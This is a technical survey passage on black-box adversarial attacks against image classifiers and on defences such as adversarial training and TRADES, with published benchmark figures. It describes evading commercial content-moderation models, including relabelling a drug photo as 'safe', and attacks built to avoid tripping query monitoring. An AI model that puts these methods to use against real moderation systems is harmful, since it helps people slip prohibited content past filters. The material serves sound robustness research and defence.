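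Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that untargeted Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average on ImageNet than the best earlier L-infinity attack.

### How the attacks compare

Researchers tested these attacks on different networks, with different perturbation budgets and query limits, so their published figures are hard to rank. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 score-based attacks under the same conditions. Its main comparison used ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. Untargeted attacks were stopped after 10,000 queries and targeted ones after 100,000, because most targeted attacks failed on every image with only 10,000.

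In the benchmark, which covers only attacks published up to 2023, MCG did best overall, closely followed by PRGF. Both combine queries with information from substitute models. Square Attack was the best random-search method. SignHunter, which estimates only the gradient's signs, was the best of the methods that estimate a gradient from queries alone.

The table compares some of these results with those of the original studies. Budgets are in L-infinity except for ZOO, which had no fixed limit and was designed to keep the L2 change small.

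| Attack | Tested by | Images and goal | Budget | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | Average L2 change of 1.20 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Central differences, ten steps | Bhagoji and colleagues | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8/255 | 61,440 | 100% |
| Same, in groups of eight | Bhagoji and colleagues | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8/255 | 7,680 | 99.0% |
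| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 11,650 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES | Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | 32/255 | At most 10,000 | 79% |
| Square Attack | Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | 1/255 | At most 10,000 | 31% |
| Square Attack | Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | 32/255 | At most 10,000 | 100% |

The two results for NES show how much the limit on queries matters. Ilyas and colleagues let the attack run for up to a million queries, and it nearly always reached its target. Zheng and colleagues stopped it at 10,000, and it did worse even though its goal was easier and it could change each pixel more than twice as much. Every other attack they tested succeeded on all the images when pixels could change by up to 32/255, but none succeeded on more than 31% when the limit was 1/255.

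Some models and images also take more queries to attack than others. Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often on two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. On some images, nearly every attack failed. The researchers plotted the model's regions around these images and found that the nearest borders were far away.

The results for attacks that use substitutes may be too favourable. Some of these attacks make only a few queries per image and use the answers to decide how much weight to give each of several substitutes. *TransferBench* (2025) argues that researchers had tested such attacks only in optimistic conditions, without examining how the choice of substitutes affected success, how the attacks performed against robust models, or whether the queries were necessary. If the substitutes closely resembled the hidden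 model, an ordinary transfer attack might have worked without any queries.

### Tests on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Bhagoji and colleagues tested their attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that detects sexual content and one that moderates content more generally. Clarifai returned a score for every category, and the scores added up to one. They took the logarithms of these scores, estimated the gradient using random groups of pixels, and caused the first model to misclassify 20 of 21 images. Each image took about 200 queries and roughly a minute. They also altered a photograph of a white drug and a syringe, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. After 197 queries, the moderation model's label changed from "drug", with a confidence of 1.0, to "safe", with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still see what the photograph showed.

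These models had only a few categories, and the attackers knew the score of each. Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack because it had several thousand labels, Google did not publish the full list, and the service returned only the top few for each image. The number of labels returned varied, and their scores did not add up to one.

A short list does not hinder an untargeted attacker much, since the two largest scores are enough to compute the margin. A targeted attacker has a more serious problem. If the target is "dog" and the list for a photograph of skiers contains only "skiing" and "snow", there is no "dog" score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by working backwards from a picture of a dog:

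1. Start with a photograph that the service labels "dog".
2. Move its pixels towards those of the skiing photograph, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the list.
3. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and change the image to raise the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is within the budget of the skiing photograph and "dog" comes first.

They first tested this on the ImageNet network, with access to only the top label and its probability. The attack succeeded on 93.7% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,650 with the full list of probabilities to 49,624, about four times as many. A version that used no scores at all needed a median of 2.8 million queries, more than 50 times as many again.

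An attack on Google Cloud Vision produced a picture that still looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the ImageNet tests. This was only one photograph, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the scores don't have to be true probabilities as long as they rise and fall with changes to the image.

### Whether calibration matters

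A service might return probabilities that are badly calibrated, or correct them with temperature scaling. Neither makes much difference to an attacker who can see enough digits. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities still gives the difference between their logits, now divided by the temperature T:

ln(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − z_j) / T

Dividing the logits by the temperature T makes the gradient T times smaller but leaves its direction unchanged, so an attacker who uses only the signs of its components takes the same steps and doesn't need to know T. At a temperature of 2, for example, the gradient of the stop sign's margin changes from (3, −1) to (1.5, −0.5).

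This holds for the margin but not for every score. With three or more classes, temperature can change the direction in which the cross-entropy loss rises fastest, because it changes the weight of each rival class. For the stop sign, the gradient of the loss is (−0.85, 0.12) at a temperature of 1 and (−0.62, −0.08) at 2, so the sign for pixel b reverses. Brightening b favours "yield" and counts against "speed limit", and the higher temperature gives "speed limit" more weight. The attacker can avoid this by using the margin. Other calibration methods may do more than rescale the logits. Some map every score in a range to a single value, which hides small changes within the range.

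### Why the number of digits matters

The attacker has to see the score change, and rounding can hide this. With only two classes and a margin m, the larger probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)). Suppose a small change to an image reduces the margin from 12 to 11.9, and the service rounds to four decimals:

| Margin | Returned at temperature 1 | Returned at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0000 | 0.9820 |
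| 11.9 | 1.0000 | 0.9814 |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker sees no difference, and wouldn't until the margin fell to about 9.9. At a temperature of 3, the two margins give log-ratios of 3.999 and 3.966. Multiplying their difference by 3 recovers the change of 0.1.

Correcting an overconfident model can therefore make it easier to attack through rounded scores. The correction leaves the borders between classes in place but moves the probabilities away from 1, where rounding removes the most information. Without the correction, overconfidence hides the gradient in much the same way as defensive distillation did. Correcting an underconfident model, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested, requires a temperature below 1 and has the opposite effect.

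The format of the small probabilities also matters. If the service had returned the second class's probability as 0.0000061 and then 0.0000068, the attacker could have seen the change at either margin. In OpenAI's thought experiment, the output was "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". If the service rounded to one decimal of a percent, the margin would have to fall from about 6.9 to 6.5 before the output changed, so the attacker would need more digits than the example shows to detect a smaller change.

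Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities returned by undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to two decimals. None of their gradient-estimation attacks then succeeded more than 28.0% of the time, although several had come close to 100% before. They noted that rounding would affect legitimate users too.

They had kept the attack's settings unchanged, however, so this is not a test against an attacker who knows about the rounding. If the service rounds to the nearest r, each returned value can be off by r/2. A central difference of the probability can then be off by as much as

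r / 2h

If the model rounds its probabilities to two decimals, a step h of 0.01 can give a rounding error of up to 0.5 in the estimated slope, which is larger than many of the slopes the attacker wants to measure. With a step of 0.1, the rounding error is at most 0.05. The attacker can't increase h indefinitely, because the model's curvature causes more error over a longer step.

Changing all the pixels together helps more. For an image with 150,528 inputs, changing them all by h in a random direction typically moves the score about 388 times as far as changing one typical pixel by h, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Rounding that hides the effect of a single pixel may therefore leave the effect of a random direction, or of one of Square Attack's patches, easy to detect.

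## Attacks that see only the predicted label, since 2017

A service can reveal less than rounded probabilities by returning only the label. In OpenAI's thought experiment, this gave the attacker no hint about which changes to try. But an attacker can get hints by first moving to the border between two classes, where tiny changes often flip the label.

### What a label reveals at the border

The two-pixel stop sign has both pixels at 0.5, and no change smaller than 0.25 per pixel alters its label. An attacker who tries a thousand random changes below that size gets "stop" every time and learns nothing about which direction is best. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes the same difficulty mathematically: the attacker's objective is discontinuous, so it has no slope to measure.

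Suppose pixel a is at 0.2 and pixel b at 0.6, where "stop" and "yield" tie. Darkening a even slightly gives "yield", and brightening it even slightly gives "stop". Close up, the border is nearly flat, so about half of all small random changes land on each side of it. An attacker who knows which side each change lands on can estimate the direction of the margin's gradient, which is perpendicular to the border.

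### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues used this idea in the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work directly on large image classifiers without a substitute model. Most attacks start from the original image and change it until the label is wrong. The Boundary Attack starts with a wrong label and makes the image more like the original:

1. Start from any image that the model gets wrong. Random noise will do for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of the target class for a targeted one.
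2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the border is flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should leave the input misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps, and when half or more do, it lengthens them. It stops when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

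On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final changes were smaller than those of the full-access Carlini-Wagner attack, with a median squared change per input of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. But the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. An attacker can stop much earlier if the change only has to escape notice. In one targeted example, the attack started from an image of a dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only the cat, but the model still labelled the image "dalmatian".

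Defensive distillation made little difference, because the attack never uses the gradient that distillation hides. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to fool a distilled network were about one and a half times as long as for an ordinary one. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. The attack succeeded on the examples they showed, although most required much larger changes than those for the ImageNet networks, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

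### Rebuilding a score from labels

Ilyas and colleagues found a way to get something like a probability from labels alone. They made 50 copies of an image, added a little random noise to each, and counted how many received the target label. If the target is "dog" and 30 of the 50 copies receive that label, the image scores 0.6. If a small change to the image raises the count to 34, the score rises to 0.68, and the attacker knows the change helped. When a service returns a ranked list of labels, the attacker can also use the position of "dog" in the list.

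The method then uses NES to estimate the gradient of this score, as if the service had returned the score itself. The image has to stay near the border, because the score doesn't change if all 50 copies get the same label. The method therefore works backwards from a picture of the target class, as the attack on Google Cloud Vision did.

The label-only attack took a median of 2.8 million queries, 240 times as many as with all the probabilities and 56 times as many as with just the top one. The second ratio is close to 50 because each reading of the score takes 50 queries instead of one. The attack succeeded on 90% of images, though the researchers tried it on only 100.

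### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the wrong side of the border, even though a failed step also shows where the border is. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses failed steps as well as successful ones. Each round of the attack finds the border, estimates its direction and takes a step.

Binary search finds the border. The attacker draws a straight line from the original image to a misclassified one, queries the midpoint, and keeps whichever half has different labels at its two ends. Suppose the attacker of the stop sign starts from an image with a at 0.1 and b at 0.8, which the toy classifier labels "yield":

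| Query | Distance along the line | Pixel a | Pixel b | Label | Border lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.650 | Stop | 0.500 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.725 | Yield | 0.500 and 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.688 | Stop | 0.625 and 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.225 | 0.706 | Yield | 0.625 and 0.688 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.238 | 0.697 | Stop | 0.656 and 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 0.231 | 0.702 | Yield | 0.656 and 0.672 |

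The true crossing is two-thirds of the way along. Each query halves the remaining interval, so a precise estimate takes few queries. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues used for L2 attacks, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 26 queries.

The attacker then probes around the last "yield" image, moving a very short distance in random directions. Each direction u_k is a list of numbers with a total length of 1. The answer φ_k is +1 if the label is wrong, as the attacker wants, and −1 if it is right. With B probes, the estimate is

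(1/B) × (φ_1 u_1 + φ_2 u_2 + … + φ_B u_B)

Four probes of length 0.01 might go like this:

| Direction (a, b) | Label | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Stop | −1 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Stop | −1 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | Yield | +1 |
| (−1, 0) | Yield | +1 |

Multiplying each direction by its answer and averaging gives (−0.8, 0.2). The direction that favours "yield" most is (−3, 1), so the estimate is about 4 degrees off. If the starting point is slightly to one side of the border, most answers will be the same. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average answer from each one. For example, if 70 of 100 probes give +1 and the rest give −1, the average is 0.4, so each +1 becomes 0.6 and each −1 becomes −1.4.

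Finally, the attacker steps away from the border in the estimated direction and runs another binary search back towards the original. A step of 0.2 takes the toy image to about 0.04 and 0.75. The border on the new line is 0.321 from the original in L2 distance, down from 0.333 on the first line. The smallest possible distance is 0.316. The real attack uses 100 probes in the first round, then more probes and shorter steps in later rounds.

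The estimate also works well in large images, though less easily than the two-pixel example suggests. For an image with 150,528 inputs, measuring slopes along 100 random directions gave a cosine of about 0.026 with the true gradient. Using only the sign of each slope multiplies this by √(2/π), or about 0.8, reducing it to 0.021. Each sign also takes one query at the border, whereas a central difference takes two. A label at the border is therefore nearly as useful as a score. Label-only attacks need more queries mainly because the attacker must start from a badly altered image and keep finding the border again, while a score-based attacker can make progress from the original image straight away.

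Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on residual networks. The table gives the median L-infinity size of the change after a set number of queries. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
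| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary | 0.379 | 0.289 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The Boundary Attack was designed for L2 distance, so this comparison is a little unfair to it, but HopSkipJump also clearly outperformed it in L2. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained hard. Even after 20,000 queries, the median change was nearly twice the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed.

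Chen and colleagues also tried HopSkipJump on defended MNIST networks, with perturbations limited to 0.3. It fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries. Against an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, but an iterated attack with full access to the network succeeded on only 7.4%, so this network really was harder to fool.

### From a million queries to a few dozen

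*RoBIC* (2021), a robustness benchmark, traces how quickly the number of queries needed for label-only attacks fell. The earliest attacks took about a million queries per image. Later ones took tens of thousands, then thousands, and by 2021 two attacks needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet.

One of the two, *RayS* (Jinghui Chen, 2020), simplified the search by moving every pixel up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each pixel. RayS starts with all the signs positive, flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the border closer. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on. For the toy stop sign, brightening both pixels never changes the label. Flipping the sign for pixel a brings the border to a distance of 0.25, the best possible result in L-infinity and the same as the fast gradient sign method's.

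RayS can also expose gradient masking. Several defences with excellent reported results had robust accuracy up to 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD.

RayS runs a binary search to measure how far away the border is in each promising direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids much of this work by testing two directions at the same distance. If one gives a wrong label and the other doesn't, the first is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find the exact distance to the border in either direction.

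Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the direction in which the search starts. Their method, DPAttack, chooses it from the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the original image, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the border in this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for the all-positive direction that RayS starts with. With a budget of 0.05, many images were nearly misclassified before the search began. DPAttack fooled the network on 55% of images within 50 queries and on all of them within 3,000. Its median was 39 queries, compared with 100 for ADBA and 252 for RayS.

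In the same test, HopSkipJump fooled the network on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with its original results, in which the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, well within the budget. The lead over ADBA and RayS is therefore better evidence of progress than the lead over HopSkipJump.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision. With a budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. Part of this success may come from overlapping labels, since the top label may be easy to displace when another means almost the same thing. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's service, for example, it returned both "dog" and "dog like mammal" for the altered image of skiers.

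Making a model give a particular wrong label is still much harder than making it give any wrong label. In tests reported in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a version of RayS adapted for targeted attacks never succeeded on ImageNet within 5,000 queries. Most directions never reach the target class, however far the attacker moves the image along them. GuidedRay therefore takes a picture of the target class, crops, rotates or recolours it, and moves each pixel of the original image up or down towards the result. On ImageNet, directions based on a picture of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions based on pictures of other classes.

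These are the success rates that the two studies reported, using GuidedRay with a single picture of the target class:

| Attack | Images and goal | Budget | Within 1,000 queries | Within 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack | ImageNet, untargeted | 0.05 | 97.5% | 100% |
| GuidedRay | CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.03 | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| GuidedRay | ImageNet, targeted | 0.2 | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay | CIFAR-10, targeted, adversarially trained model | 0.03 | 2.6% | 5.7% |

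A budget of 0.2, or 51/255, allows changes that are easy to see. Giving GuidedRay 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised its ImageNet success rate to 77.4%. Adversarial training was fairly effective against DPAttack, which fooled adversarially trained models on 21% to 23% of CIFAR-10 images and about half of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries.

### What hiding the probabilities buys

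An adversarial example found using a model's scores will still work after the provider switches to returning only labels, because the switch does not change the model's decision boundaries.

Hiding the probabilities makes a new adversarial example slower and more expensive to find. At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues would have cost about $28 with all the probabilities and $6,700 with labels alone. Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the attack would take six and a half minutes with all the probabilities and 26 hours with labels alone.

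The ratio of 240 overstates today's gap in queries because it comes from an early, inefficient label-only method. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands, a gap of perhaps a hundredfold. DPAttack's median of 39 queries shows the gap can nearly disappear for an untargeted attack on an undefended model. At Clarifai's old price, those 39 queries would cost nine cents. Hiding the probabilities is therefore most useful against targeted attacks, which still take thousands of queries and often fail.

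A higher query count matters if the attacker pays for each query, has to wait for it, or risks getting caught, but it matters very little if the model runs on the attacker's own phone or if one success is worth thousands of dollars. On systems that block harmful content, a blocked query can get the sender's account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that label-only attacks produce many blocked queries, because they probe the border between allowed and blocked inputs and about half of those probes land on the blocked side.

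Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that cut blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some need far more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that the most effective one, a stealthy version of HopSkipJump, makes about 10 million queries for every 1,000 blocked. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred blocked queries are enough to alert a defender. Returning only labels while monitoring queries may therefore deter an attacker whom neither measure would stop alone.

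Hiding the probabilities also hurts honest users, who can no longer set confidence thresholds or weigh the model's answer against other evidence. Removing only the less likely labels does less harm. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers test such attacks, notes that Google's service has tens of thousands of possible labels and that scores for all of them would probably not help ordinary users. But this also protects the model less, since most of the extra queries Ilyas and colleagues needed came from losing the last probability.

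A service could also answer "unknown" whenever its confidence is low. Honest users would keep some of the benefit, and Chen and colleagues thought this might hinder label-only attacks by widening the gap between classes. But it would also create a new border between "stop" and "unknown", closer to the original image, that an attacker could probe in the same way.

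## Adversarial training, since 2017

Adversarial training tries to move the borders between classes, which masking a model's gradient and hiding its probabilities both leave in place. The trainer alters training images to fool the model, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on the altered images. Of the defences described so far, only this one has preserved much of a model's accuracy against attackers with full access, although the best models still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

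### Training on fast-gradient examples

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical in 2014, because their fast gradient sign method could produce new examples at every training step. They minimised the average of two losses:

½ × loss(x) + ½ × loss(x + ε × sign(g))

Here g is the current model's input gradient, so the adversarial examples change as the weights do. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, training on these examples cut a maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely expose the network's weaknesses.

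In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried a similar method on ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each training batch with one-step adversarial examples. Against one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point. But an iterated attack with the same budget reduced accuracy to 7.5%, barely better than the 5.5% of an ordinary network.

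Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones. The method uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the network had learned to recover the label from that change. They avoided this "label leaking" by using an attack that targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

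Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why the defence failed against iterated attacks. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by making its gradient misleading. Suppose darkening a pixel by 0.03 would greatly increase the loss, but the loss dips slightly over the first 0.001. The gradient at the original image then points towards brightening the pixel, so an attacker who takes one large step changes the pixel in the wrong direction.

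Their measurements on an ImageNet network fit this explanation. After one-step training, the average cosine between the changes made by single-step and iterated attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, while the gradient grew larger. One-step examples made on an ordinary network caused a 36.3% error rate, compared with 26.6% for examples made with the trained network's own gradient, because training had unintentionally produced gradient masking.

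As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network could not distort. This helped against transferred attacks, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that it did not stop PGD with full access to the network.

### The min-max problem

That paper, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT, put a much stronger attack inside the training loop. It defines the goal as a single problem:

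minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

θ stands for the weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is any change within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. The attacker chooses δ after the weights are fixed and with full knowledge of them, so the formula covers attackers with full access to the model. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it.

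Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry's team approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
4. Give each altered image its original label.
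5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using only the altered images, and update the weights to lower the loss.
6. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch.

Step 6 is necessary because an example made for the old weights may no longer be the worst case for the new ones.

The two-pixel stop sign shows how adversarial training differs from ordinary training. With a budget of 0.1, the worst change darkens pixel a to 0.4 and brightens pixel b to 0.6, which raises the loss from 0.349 to 0.464. The table shows the margin between "stop" and "yield" after one training step at a learning rate of 1, which subtracts the whole weight gradient from the weights.

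| Image used for the step | Margin formula | Margin on the original image | Lowest margin within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3a − b | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Original | 3.28a − 0.72b | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial | 3.29a − 0.57b | 1.36 | 0.97 |

Both steps raise the margin. After the ordinary step, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.40, because the absolute values of the two weights still add up to 4. The adversarial step corrects pixel b's weight more strongly, since the attacker had brightened that pixel, and this reduces the attacker's effect to 0.39. Training repeats such small corrections many thousands of times.

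Updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacker's chosen image can also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. Mądry's team also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

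Small networks trained against PGD ended up labelling every image with the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Adversarial training needs a larger network because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images by class.

### Why full access does not undo this defence

The team's largest CIFAR-10 network had these accuracies under attack, all with a budget of 8/255:

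| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

Against the adversarially trained network, iterated attacks do more damage than single-step ones, and attacks using the network's own gradient do more damage than transferred ones. A masked gradient would produce the opposite pattern. The gradient works properly, but following it often doesn't lead to a wrong label within the perturbation budget.

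Gradient masking leaves a model's nearby adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find. An attacker can still find them by repairing the gradient, using one from a substitute model or estimating one from queries. Adversarial training removes many of these examples, so more information about the model helps an attacker much less. Training has also already run gradient-based attacks on the model thousands of times, and each success changed the weights. Under the 2018 attacks by Athalye and colleagues, this defence kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure originally reported.

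This is still evidence from attacks, not a proof, because PGD only approximates the worst case. More than half of the test images remained vulnerable in 2017.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two kinds. Some images are wrong before anyone alters them. Others are right but lie so close to a border that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind:

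loss(x, y) + β × [the maximum over δ of the divergence between p(x) and p(x + δ)]

p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives for image x. The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second penalises the model if its probabilities change under attack, whether or not they were originally right. Implementations usually measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. For the stop sign, a budget of 0.1 allows a divergence of about 0.018. With β set to 6, the total loss is 0.349 + 6 × 0.018, or about 0.46.

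The setting β lets the trainer choose between the two kinds of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On a larger network of the kind Mądry's team had used, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, with 84.9% clean accuracy. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

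### Synthetic images

The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, so training can include unlabelled images. Extra images matter because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without becoming robust on new ones. Since 2021, researchers have made the extra images with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

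Better image generators made classifiers more robust. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10, 4.58 percentage points above the previous record.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues showed how much the synthetic images contribute. They trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real images and synthetic ones from a pool of 50 million. With real images alone, its clean accuracy was 77.2% and its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9%. When nine-tenths of the images were synthetic, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Even with no real images, the transformer did almost as well.

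Further gains have been smaller. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representation of each image to guide training. This raised one network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the results:

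loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E is a floor that scaling can't lower. The β here is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the β in TRADES. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The formula showed that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the number of training images. By balancing the two, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation. With more computation, they set a new record of 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

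It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and better training methods could change it.

To estimate human performance, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and human accuracy would be 96.46%.

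Three people from the research team are a small sample. The attack had also targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well humans would withstand an attack designed for them. But the invalid images reveal a flaw in the benchmark. A budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a 32 by 32 image shows, and a model shouldn't keep its original answer when that happens.

### The most robust models in 2026

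*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack of the most robust model in each category. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lost on average compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches |
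|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, which modifies a robust network after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and the leaderboard was missing at least one strong competitor. The largest transformer that Wu and colleagues trained reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10, just behind the leader, and its clean accuracy of 95.76% was higher than the leader's.

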